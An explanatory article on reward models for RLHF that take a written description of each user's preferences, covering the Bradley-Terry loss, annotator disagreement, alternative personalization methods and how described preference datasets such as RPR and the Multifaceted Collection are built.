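# Reward models that read a written description of what each user prefers

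## Reward models and the users they average over

A reward model scores another model's answers. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The assistant produces an answer, the reward model gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To train the reward model itself, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to predict which one they will pick. Usually it learns a single notion of "better" from the pooled choices of many people. A newer kind of reward model also reads a sentence or a paragraph about what a particular user wants, so it can rank the same two answers differently for different users.

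### Learning from comparisons

The usual training recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the language model trains on imitating them.
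2. The model generates between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranks them. A separate reward model trains on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its step-one version, which limits how far it can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

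The gains were large enough that contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

The rankings in step two break down into *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $p$ that marks which response the labeller preferred. The reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score $r(x, y)$. It is typically a language model with its final word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

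To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training then minimises the average of

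$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong. Only the gap matters: adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so a raw score means little by itself. The usual yardstick is therefore what Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, call preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score.

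The Bradley-Terry model is a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation and denies that it implies that human values are literally a single number. But the formula includes only the prompt and the response, not the person judging them. A reward model that learns from many people's labels without any way to tell those people apart is a *pooled* reward model, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) says standard RLHF pipelines still pool labels this way.

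*Instruction tuning* means training a language model on many tasks, each with a written instruction, so that it learns to follow instructions in general. Researchers test this by leaving some tasks out of the training. Ouyang and colleagues review this work and report that studies consistently find improved performance on the left-out tasks too. InstructGPT could follow some instructions about code and in languages other than English, although its training data contained very few of either. If a model can learn to follow new written instructions, it is at least plausible that a reward model can learn to apply new written preferences.

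### A divided population

Suppose 60% of users want a short answer to some question, 40% want a detailed one, and all of them label their preferences without error. What will a reward model trained on their pooled labels learn?

Let $d$ be the score of the short answer minus the score of the detailed one. The average loss is

$$L(d) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$. The minimum comes where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. Every user gets this same gap and hence the same ranking, short above detailed. The ranking is right for all of the 60% and wrong for all of the 40%, so accuracy is 60%. No other value of $d$ does better, since any positive gap produces the same ranking and any negative gap is right only 40% of the time. A bigger model or a million more labels would not help. The loss at the optimum is 0.673,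 against 0.693 for a model that has learned nothing and scores the two answers equally.

Reinforcement learning can turn a gap as small as 0.405 into a strong lean towards the majority. The penalty in step three has a weight, usually written $\beta$, and for a given $\beta$ the best-scoring assistant multiplies its original odds of giving the short answer by $e^{0.405/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds become about 58 to 1. The assistant then gives the short answer 98% of the time, although only 60% of users prefer it.

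Suppose instead that everybody wants the short answer, but people are careless and pick the wrong one 40% of the time. The labels again split 60/40, the best gap is again 0.405, and two random labellers still agree $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Averaging is the right response here because it removes the errors, but it was a mistake in the first case. With one anonymous label per pair, the data cannot distinguish the two cases. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, to save money. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

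### How much of the disagreement is noise

Human labellers often disagree. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates as low as about 65% when people choose between two responses. That figure comes from two sources, which measure different things. One is AlpacaEval, a tool for evaluating assistants. Its PyPI page reports that a single crowd worker matched the majority of three others 65.7% of the time on about 650 instructions. Always picking the longer response did nearly as well, matching the human majority 62.2% of the time. The other source is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where two human judges, mostly graduate students, agreed in 63 to 67% of cases when they could also declare a tie, compared with 33% by chance. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 81 or 82%, compared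 with 50% by chance.

Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained their contractors, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% in a second, unscreened group. So 65% is towards the low end, and the rate depends on who judges, what they judge and how the study counts ties. Even at the high end, people disagree on nearly one pair in five.

Some of the disagreement between annotators is certainly noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the scale had a middle option, so a participant who moved to "about the same" counted as having changed sides. Still, people who repeat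 their own choices only about two-thirds of the time are unlikely to match a stranger's much more often. Removing careless annotators would not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme and found that most people were more consistent than a random baseline. Consistency varied by degree, with no separate cluster of careless annotators.

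Disagreements between annotators follow a pattern, so noise alone doesn't explain them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets that had been published with only the combined labels. Preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These counts leave out pairs on which every annotator had at most a weak preference. The researchers then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or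 a prompt that left the task open. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disputes and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

The researchers assigned these causes by reading the pairs themselves, and they agreed with one another only moderately well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was just under 0.6), so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a disagreement over whether to prefer a 356-word response or a 53-word one is very unlikely to come from a misclick.

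Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these data and tested each on 500 unseen examples. The models separated the two responses about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed, although by the arithmetic above, a 60/40 split should produce a narrow gap. Majority voting, a common way of cleaning up labels, is probably part of the explanation. It turns 60/40 into 100/0, after which the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. But the problem persisted when they trained on every individual label.

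In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) suspected that reward models track users' preferences worst on prompts with several valid answers ("What's the best season of the year?") and on pairs in which one response merely paraphrases the other. They drew 150 examples from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate, for each pair, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They compared these estimates with the predictions of a widely used open reward model. The correlation was 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several.

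Paraphrases do not seem to lower the correlation much. It was 0.631 for paraphrases and 0.640 for everything else, even though the paper's abstract lists paraphrases among the cases where reward models do badly. The first result also calls for some caution, because it rests on one fairly small reward model and on three people's guesses about what ten others would choose. The subgroup counts also do not add up (66 and 34 multi-answer examples, against a stated total of 106). The direction of the result is believable and fits what Zhang and colleagues found, but the figures are not reliable to the second decimal place.

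Padmakumar and colleagues also propose a remedy. They have a language model simulate ten votes on each training pair, and they change the loss so that it requires a wider score gap when the votes are lopsided than when they are evenly split. On multi-answer prompts the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626, with almost no loss of performance elsewhere. This method estimates the average better, which is enough for some purposes. In the 60/40 example, however, even a reward model that perfectly estimated the average at 60% would rank the answers wrongly for two users in five.

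### Supplying what the prompt leaves out

Sensible people can rank the same two answers in opposite orders because they assume different circumstances. Pitis and colleagues suggest that most preference pairs require judgements that are not "basic", the economist Amartya Sen's term for value judgements that are supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to a question about etiquette may depend on where they live. When the prompt leaves this out, each labeller has to assume something, and pooled training combines the assumptions by what amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count.

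The missing fact may be about the situation rather than the person. Cheng and colleagues imagine someone who asks for the most valuable films. In a film seminar, that person may want an analysis of acting and cinematography, but at a business event they may want to hear about commercial value, so knowing who is asking would not settle which answer is better.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested training models that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. Pitis and colleagues add the missing context to the reward model's input. The score $r(x, y)$ becomes $r(c, x, y)$, where $c$ is a *preference description*, free-form text about what the user wants from a response. In the 60/40 example, $c$ might be "Keep it short" for some users and "Explain it in detail" for the rest. One reward model can then score the short answer well above the detailed one under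 the first description and well below it under the second. This removes the 60% ceiling, provided that the model uses the description.

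## What a free-form preference description is, and what else could stand in for it

Four properties distinguish a preference description from other ways of fitting a reward model to a user:

- The vocabulary is open. The writer can mention anything, including things that nobody thought of when training the reward model.
- People can read it, so they can check it and correct it.
- It arrives at the moment of scoring, so it can change from one prompt to the next.
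- A new description requires no retraining. The reward model's parameters stay as they are and only its input changes.

Researchers also call a preference description a criterion, context, principle or system message, and its contents vary. Pitis and colleagues use the example of a prompt for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. A *criterion* names the features that matter, such as "Considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry". A *scenario* gives only the circumstances, such as a student preparing for a national business competition, and the reward model has to infer which features matter. Both favour the response about sales. If the student is writing for a nutrition class instead, the response about vitamins should rank higher. This is a *preference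 reversal*, in which the same two responses are ranked in opposite orders under two descriptions. A *user profile* is broader because it describes a person and applies to all of that person's prompts.

Formally, a description is just more prompt, and Pitis and colleagues define it that way. Separating it from the prompt is still useful, because a researcher can hold the prompt and both responses fixed, change the description, and see whether the ranking changes.

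The idea also works outside chat. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare recordings of a robot at work and describe in their own words how one is better. A single reward model then takes any one of these criteria as text and scores a whole recording on it.

### Four alternatives

Text is only one way to tell a reward model whose preferences to apply.

| What adapts the reward model | What a new user supplies | Training for a new user | Can the user read it? |
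|---|---|---|---|
| Preference description | A sentence or a paragraph | None | Yes |
| Separate reward model | Many labelled pairs | Fine-tuning a whole model | No |
| Weights on fixed attributes | A few numbers | None | Yes |
| Learned user embedding | Some labelled pairs | Depends on the method | No |
| Learned reward features | A few dozen labelled pairs | Fitting a short list of weights | Partly |

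**A separate reward model** for each group of users is the most direct option. Cheng and colleagues trained one for each of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They first trained a language model into a general reward model on fewer than 200,000 ordinary preference pairs, then trained it further on pairs from a single domain. Labels from practitioners would have been expensive, so they had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 queries as an expert in each domain. In the pairs for the business model, the business answer was preferred to all the others.

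With a separate model for each user, nobody has to put a preference into words, and the model can in principle learn any pattern in its user's labels. But a user with a new need has to supply new labels and wait for another round of training. The film lover in the earlier example would need one model for the seminar, another for the business event and some way to switch between them. Further training can also make a model lose some of what the general model had learned. Cheng and colleagues reduced this loss by using more varied general data and by training the reward model to imitate preferred responses as well as rank them.

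**Weights on fixed attributes** avoid the retraining. The developer chooses a short list of $K$ attributes, the system scores each outcome on all of them, and the user's weights determine the total:

$$r_w = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) represents a user's preferences as weights on up to five attributes of how a simulated robot searches a house for an object. For time efficiency, exploration and safety, in that order, it suggests weights of (0, 0.3, 0.7) for a search at midnight near a sleeping child and (1, 0, 0) for a user in a hurry. Suppose a fast, clumsy route scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) on these attributes and a slow, careful one scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.9). The careful route wins by 0.78 to 0.29 at midnight, and the fast one wins by 0.9 to 0.3 when the user is in a hurry, so weights can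 produce preference reversals too. The robot needs no retraining when the weights change because it was trained with randomly drawn weights.

A user of this system can also type an instruction, which ChatGPT converts into weights. The text is still not a preference description in the sense used here, because the reward calculation receives only the weights. "Stay out of the nursery" has to become some mixture of speed, exploration and safety, and any part of the instruction that those attributes don't capture is lost. Whatever the weights, the formula also can't rank a route below one that it equals or beats on every attribute, or separate two routes that score the same on all of them.

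*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the attributes. Tags in the assistant's prompt specify which attributes the user wants and how strongly, but the system removes them before passing the prompt to the reward model. The reward model classifies the answer's level on all three attributes, and a formula combines only the results for the requested ones. Users might like finer levels, but these are harder to classify. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, picked the right level 96% of the time under the coarsest scheme and 38% under the finest.

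A single set of weights per user also assumes that an attribute matters equally in every comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes instead that the relevant attributes and their weights depend on the prompt and the two responses. This is an assumption, not a finding, but it is the more plausible one. Someone who wants a one-line weather forecast may well want a long explanation of an employment contract, and a single weight on length will serve them badly in at least one case.

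**A learned user embedding** is a list of numbers that represents a user and is learned from that user's choices. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Liu (2024) built each embedding from a part common to all users and a personal offset. The reward model receives the embedding before the text, as though it were an extra word. They trained the model on 23,292 comparisons of Reddit summaries, made by the ten most active labellers in a public dataset. Its accuracy for those ten was 61.7%, compared with 60.3% for a pooled reward model.

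The gain is small, and it may have little to do with information about the individual. For labellers outside the training data, the reward model used only the common part of the embedding, which contains nothing specific to them, yet its accuracy on their preferences rose by the same 1.45 percentage points.

New users are a difficulty for this approach, and *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) borrows a solution from recommender systems. It builds a graph that links users to the responses they liked or disliked, and learns the embeddings from that graph. Users with similar choices end up with similar embeddings even if they never judged the same pair of responses. A new user labels a few pairs and receives a weighted average of the embeddings of like-minded users, with no further training. The tests used 10,000 simulated users in two or four groups, where everyone in a group had the same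 priority, such as honesty. This setting favours the method because every new user shares a priority with thousands of others, while a real person with unusual tastes might have no close match.

Embeddings can capture tastes that a user has never put into words, which descriptions may miss, but the user cannot inspect or edit an embedding. A user who wants simpler answers this afternoon because a child is reading along would have to supply new labels to get them.

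**Learned reward features** are the closest rival to descriptions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the score for user $h$ as

$$r_h(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

This resembles the weighted sum above, except that the system learns the attributes $\phi_i$ instead of a developer choosing them. It learns them from many people's choices, together with a set of weights for each person. For a new user, it keeps the attributes fixed and fits only the weights, which is a simple logistic regression. The weights can be negative, so an attribute that one user likes can lower a response's score for another.

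In the main experiments, a new user had to rank only about 30 pairs of responses. The users were synthetic, and each was defined by liking or disliking 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten ranked pairs from a new user, the method predicted further choices correctly about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten ranked pairs in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, and what a language model has learned about human tastes is of little use with these users, since few real people have independent opinions on adverbs and synonyms. The result is a reason to be cautious about inferring preferences from a handful of examples, but it doesn't directly show whether a model can apply a preference that somebody has written down.

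The features can capture only preferences on which people in the training data differed. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the training error can differ from the error in the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, that limit does not shrink to zero, however many pairs each of them ranks. Adding raters does shrink it, so for a fixed budget the limit is lowest when many raters rank one pair each. Even then, if no rater cared whether an answer would suit a seven-year-old, the system may have no feature for that preference, whereas a parent could write it in a description.

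### The case for descriptions

The argument for using text has four premises:

1. Which response is better often depends on circumstances that the prompt leaves out.
2. Text can state those circumstances.
3. A reward model that receives the text will score responses accordingly.
4. Such text can capture what a real person wants.

If premise 1 is false, descriptions are unnecessary. If any of the others is false, they don't work reliably.

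Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgements supports premise 1, because a single counterexample can show that a judgement is non-basic. "The plain-language answer is better" may look basic, but it doesn't hold if the person asking is a doctor. A preference reversal is a written counterexample of this kind. No one can prove that a judgement is basic, because somebody can always think of another circumstance.

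A judgement that could reverse in theory may rarely do so in practice, because one response is often just worse. Preference Bench, a set of 1,998 pairs that GPT-4 generated along with their criteria, contains mostly clear-cut pairs. When Pitis and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the criterion as well as the responses, its accuracy rose only from 85.4% to 86.0%. So the value of descriptions depends on how many prompts are ambiguous. Some disagreements also remain after everyone has stated their circumstances. Two doctors on the same ward may want answers of different lengths simply as a matter of taste. A description can record that preference, but it gives no reason to think either doctor is right.

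Premise 2 is harder to defend for preferences that don't break down into parts. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of somebody who prefers a football to a basketball but has no general opinion about the bounciness, colour or size of balls. They could write "I prefer footballs", which is accurate but useless for choosing between two tennis rackets. Preferences about tone and humour may often be like this. Words are also imprecise about degree, so two people who both ask for "fairly formal" answers may want different levels of formality.

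A reward model can receive a description and still score much as it would without one. *Omni-Reward* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was about 26% lower when the written criterion conflicted with the model's default choice than when the two agreed.

Barreto and colleagues object to premise 4 because people "often cannot fully articulate the reasons" for their preferences. This is partly why they chose to learn from rankings, since people can rank two responses without explaining their choice. They also point out that one person can play different roles at home and at the office, or on weekdays and at weekends, so even an accurate self-description may cover only part of that person's life. The usual reply is that users don't have to write the description themselves, because a language model can draft one from their past choices. That makes the description easier to produce, but it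 doesn't help when text cannot express the preference.

Premises 3 and 4 can fail together, and Pitis and colleagues show how the errors add up. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true score gap between two responses for a user whose correct description is $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the reward model's estimate of that gap. If the reward model receives some other description $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; \underbrace{|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|}_{\text{reading error}} + \underbrace{|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|}_{\text{description error}}$$

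The reading error would remain even with the right description. The description error is the shift in the estimate from using the wrong one.

Suppose a user wants short answers and the true gap in favour of the short response is 3. A reward model that reads "Keep it short" estimates 2.5, so the reading error is 0.5. If it is given the wrong description, "Explain it in detail", it estimates −2.5. This adds a description error of 5, for a total error of 5.5. The pooled reward model in the earlier 60/40 example would have estimated 0.405, an error of about 2.6. A wrong description can therefore be worse than none, and the error grows the more closely the reward model follows it.

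### Hard cases

A free-form description can give away the answer, as in "The preferred response is the one that begins with 'Pineapple'". This makes the reading error zero, but the writer has to judge the responses instead of the reward model, and the description doesn't help with the next prompt. An empty description, at the opposite extreme, can't be misread but leaves all the ambiguity in place. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes, and their results fit this. Their fine-tuned reward model agreed with the labels 98.5% of the time given a criterion for each prompt, 96.2% given a scenario and 80.3% given one profile for all prompts. The comparison is rough because the profile labels came from GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of each profile.

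Descriptions can give away the answer in less obvious ways. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions for 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare assistants. Their reward model matched 77.2% of the choices with no description and 78.1% with one that GPT-4 wrote from the prompt and the two responses. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had picked, the reward model matched 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from real insight into what the person wanted, and some probably comes from the person's choice leaking into the text. Telling these apart requires testing the description on responses that its writer had not seen.

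**The description is too vague to decide.** "Use a friendly tone" is enough to choose between a warm response and a curt one, but not between a short friendly response and a long friendly one, so whether a description is too vague depends on the pair being compared. Pitis and colleagues treat the prompt and description as a partial statement of what the user intends. On their account, the right score is an average over the intentions that remain possible, weighted by how likely each one is. The reward model should therefore fall back on a sensible default when the description doesn't cover the difference between two responses.

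A description that doesn't mention a preference is different from one that states the user has none. For example, one test description announces a game of nonsense and calls for ratings that have nothing to do with the response. This instruction is clear, so the reward model should pick each response about half the time rather than fall back on a default.

A free-form description can contradict itself. For example, "Stay under 50 words and cover every exception" may be impossible to satisfy. The reward model still has to rank a 40-word summary against a 300-word treatment, and the text does not determine which failure is worse. A user who sets numerical weights has to settle this trade-off in advance, but one who writes free-form text can leave it open, often without noticing. Such text still counts as a preference description, but any label on the pair is partly a guess.

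Some descriptions only look contradictory. "Short for recipes, long for contracts" is a consistent rule with two parts. In another test from Pitis and colleagues, the stated preference is for low-quality responses that could serve as examples of what an assistant should not do. A teacher might want such examples, and the correct ranking is then the reverse of the usual one.

**The description asks for something harmful.** A user may want answers that endorse a false medical claim or demean a neighbour's religion. Such a request is still a preference description, whether or not a developer should act on it, because it states what the user wants and determines a ranking. Barreto and colleagues want developers to distinguish real disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts and breaches of widely held ethical norms. This distinction is easier to enforce with written descriptions than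 with embeddings, because a developer can read the request and refuse it.

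## How descriptions are attached to preference pairs

A reward model can learn to apply descriptions only from examples that contain them. Ordinary preference datasets record which response somebody picked but not what that person wanted, so researchers must build *described pairs*. A described pair $(c, x, y_1, y_2, p)$ consists of a description, a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better under that description.

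Paying people to write descriptions for tens of thousands of preference pairs would be expensive. Three large public datasets use language models instead. In Omni-RewardData, a language model wrote descriptions for existing responses. In the Multifaceted Collection, a language model wrote both the descriptions and the responses. In RPR, a language model designed each item so that a second description reverses the ranking of the two responses.

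### Writing the description last

*Omni-Reward* is a project on reward models that judge images, video and audio as well as text. Its researchers made described pairs in three steps:

1. They took a prompt and two responses from an existing preference dataset.
2. GPT-4o wrote a description of what a user might want, chosen to favour one of the two responses, and recorded which one it favoured.
3. GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma-3-12B, checked that the description really did favour that response.

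Checking a finished item is easier than writing one, so even weaker models can catch some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

The project's test set uses the same five-part format, although people wrote its descriptions. One item looks like this:

- **Description:** "The response should strongly discourage unethical behavior and avoid suggesting any illegal actions."
- **Prompt:** The user asks how to find the password to a neighbour's wifi network.
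- **Response 1:** It refuses, calls the idea unethical and probably illegal, and suggests sharing the cost with the neighbour.
- **Response 2:** It opens with a similar refusal, then moves on to how one gets access to a network.
- **Label:** Response 1.

Most people would probably pick Response 1 without reading the description, so training items like this one would teach a reward model very little about following descriptions.

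Described pairs make up about a fifth of Omni-RewardData. The rest are ordinary pairs from existing datasets:

| Task | Ordinary pairs | Described pairs | Share described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in text | 50,000 | 24,277 | 33% |
| Answering questions about an image | 133,124 | 28,178 | 17% |
| Generating an image | 52,944 | 17,064 | 24% |
| Generating a video | 11,795 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 247,863 | 69,519 | 22% |

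The ordinary pairs teach the reward model a default for when the user supplies no description. But none of the videos in its training data come with a description, so if a user asks for slow camera movement, the model has to apply what it learned about descriptions from text and still images.

This method is cheap, and it keeps responses from many different models. Its weakness is that GPT-4o supplies a reason that nobody actually had for the choice. For the 356-word and 53-word answers about a gold or silver necklace, GPT-4o could write "Wants a thorough comparison before buying" or "Wants a quick tip", and either description would pass the check. The three checking models can confirm that a description matches its label, but not that any user has ever wanted what it describes.

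An experiment by Pitis and colleagues shows that a language model will readily infer preferences from random choices. They needed varied user profiles for testing, so they drew 20 sets of 20 preference pairs and picked the "preferred" response in each pair at random. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a user profile from each set. Sixteen of the 20 profiles were clear enough that GPT-4 Turbo, when using them to judge new pairs, chose the same response at least 80% of the time after the two responses swapped places. This was a reasonable way to get varied profiles, since GPT-4 Turbo then relabelled the test data to match them. But because the original choices were random, the experiment shows that a fluent, usable description is poor evidence that the original labeller had that preference.

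GPT-4o sees both responses before it writes the description, so it can name the exact feature that separates them. But a real user normally says what they want before any response exists, and often mentions things that don't separate the two responses.

### Writing the responses to fit the description

In the Multifaceted Collection, the description comes first. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) wanted to train assistants on many different *system messages*, the text placed before a conversation to tell the assistant how to behave throughout it. Most open models at the time had been trained with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the researchers suspected that this was why they handled specific messages badly.

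They collected 65,653 instructions from existing preference datasets and built the rest as follows:

1. The researchers chose four broad dimensions on which preferences differ: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They divided these into 18 subdimensions and wrote 107 example values, each a short description of a quality that a good response might have.
2. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo read an example set of values and wrote a new set to suit the instruction. It did this three times, which gave three different sets.
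3. GPT-4 Turbo turned each set into a system message, using a few handwritten messages as models. This produced 196,956 messages.
4. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a response to the instruction under each system message.
5. For each instruction, the researchers took one system message and labelled its own response as preferred. The rejected response was one that GPT-4 Turbo had written for a different message.

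In one item, the user wants a Python function that takes two strings and reports which is longer. The four values are an emphasis on code, a basic understanding of programming, a choice of several solutions, and attention to "code ethics". The system message describes a Python mentor who likes to show more than one way to solve a problem and whose audience knows the basics. GPT-4 Turbo's response gives a one-line function, then a longer version that reports which string is longer. A response written for a different system message, such as one for an expert who wants only the shortest code, would be the rejected one.

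GPT-4 Turbo wrote the description before the responses existed, so the description cannot have been written to justify the label. This order also matches real use, in which someone states a preference and the assistant then tries to meet it.

The label is more doubtful because no person or model compares the two responses at this stage. The researchers assume that a response written for a given message suits it better than one written for another message, which is usually true. But if two of the value sets are much alike, or if GPT-4 Turbo's response doesn't reflect one of the values, the "rejected" response may be just as good. Lee and colleagues report that the sets for an instruction had low similarity, which makes such ties less common.

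The ethics requirement in the Python item shows a different weakness. Hardly anyone who wants to compare the lengths of two strings has a view on the morality of the code. The requirement is there because harmlessness is one of the four dimensions, and the process drew on all of them. Real users care strongly about one or two things and not at all about the rest, but the user described here has a preference on every dimension.

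The collection contains 797,904 distinct values, or about four per system message, but this number can overstate its variety because values count as distinct if their wording differs. For example, "Assumes basic programming knowledge" and "Written for someone new to coding" would count as two values, though a reward model would gain little from seeing both.

### Building reversals

Pitis and colleagues built RPR ("reasonable preference reversal") so that the prompt and responses alone would never determine the label. The essay about pineapple on pizza is one of its items.

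To make such items in bulk, the researchers went through several rounds of generation and filtering:

1. They took about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, leaving out those with an explicitly correct answer.
2. GPT-4 Turbo received each prompt with six categories from a list of 40, such as "Factual Accuracy" and "Economic Feasibility". It wrote two specific criteria from different categories, then two responses, each meant to win under one of the criteria.
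3. GPT-4 Turbo checked every item against five requirements, among them that both criteria were reasonable and both responses were good. The instructions told it to expect most items to fail. About 32,000 survived.
4. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a scenario of at most 100 words in which the criterion would matter, without stating the criterion itself. A further check removed scenarios that did not clearly favour the intended response.
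5. If either half of an item failed, the researchers discarded the whole item.

This left 10,167 training items and 1,000 test items, about a quarter of the original prompts. Each item has two responses and four descriptions (two criteria and two scenarios). The criteria alone give over 20,000 described pairs, and the scenarios give the same number again.

The researchers then answered 100 questions of each kind themselves, without seeing the labels. They agreed with the label on 97% of the criteria and 95% of the scenarios. The sample is small and the judges had designed the dataset, but the labels do seem to follow from the descriptions. This check could not show whether real users would write such descriptions.

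### Why reversals force a model to read

Suppose a reward model ignores descriptions altogether. It gives the two responses in an item the same score gap $d = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$ whichever description it receives. If the training data contain one description that favours $y_1$ and one that favours $y_2$, the average loss on that item is

$$L(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma(-d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))\big]$$

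The product in the square brackets is a probability times one minus that probability, so it is at most 1/4. The loss is therefore at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The model reaches this minimum only by scoring the two responses equally, which makes $d = 0$.

A model that ignores the descriptions has a higher average loss when it is more confident. With a gap of 3, its loss is 0.049 under one description and 3.049 under the other, for an average of 1.549. A model that reads the descriptions can have a gap of 3 under the first and −3 under the second, for an average loss of 0.049. Because the same two responses appear with both labels, a model can get below the limit only by using the description, not by being larger or memorising the training data.

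Data with a single description per pair exert much less pressure. Suppose that one response in each pair is better by general standards, and that the description favours it in 90% of pairs. A model that never reads a description can predict the label 90% of the time, with an average loss of

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

That is more than half of the way from 0.693 to zero. Over several passes through the data, the model can get closer to zero by memorising which response won each pair. So the value of the 69,519 described pairs in Omni-RewardData depends on how often GPT-4o wrote a description favouring the response that the original dataset had rejected. GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to favour either response, but the procedure did not require a second description favouring the other one.

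The Multifaceted Collection has three responses to each instruction, all from the same model, so none should be much better than the others in general, and the label should be hard to guess without the system message. The responses form three pairs, and each pair could appear twice with opposite labels, which would give six described pairs per instruction and a reversal for every pair of responses. Lee and colleagues used only one of the six. Anyone who wanted to train a reward model on reversals could build the other five from the same files with almost no extra work.

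Pitis and colleagues also trained on only some of their labels. For each item, they randomly drew one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios. They made a single pass through the data, so if the draws were independent, the limit still holds on average. This is because the two possible labels for each example are equally likely, and nothing in the prompt or the responses indicates which one the researchers drew. With repeated passes, a model could memorise the items in which the criterion and the scenario happened to favour the same response, which would be about half of them.

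The training set also includes 13,333 ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback, each with a general-purpose description such as "Overall quality" or "No context provided". These pairs teach the model which responses are good when the user hasn't asked for anything in particular, which training on reversals alone would not do.

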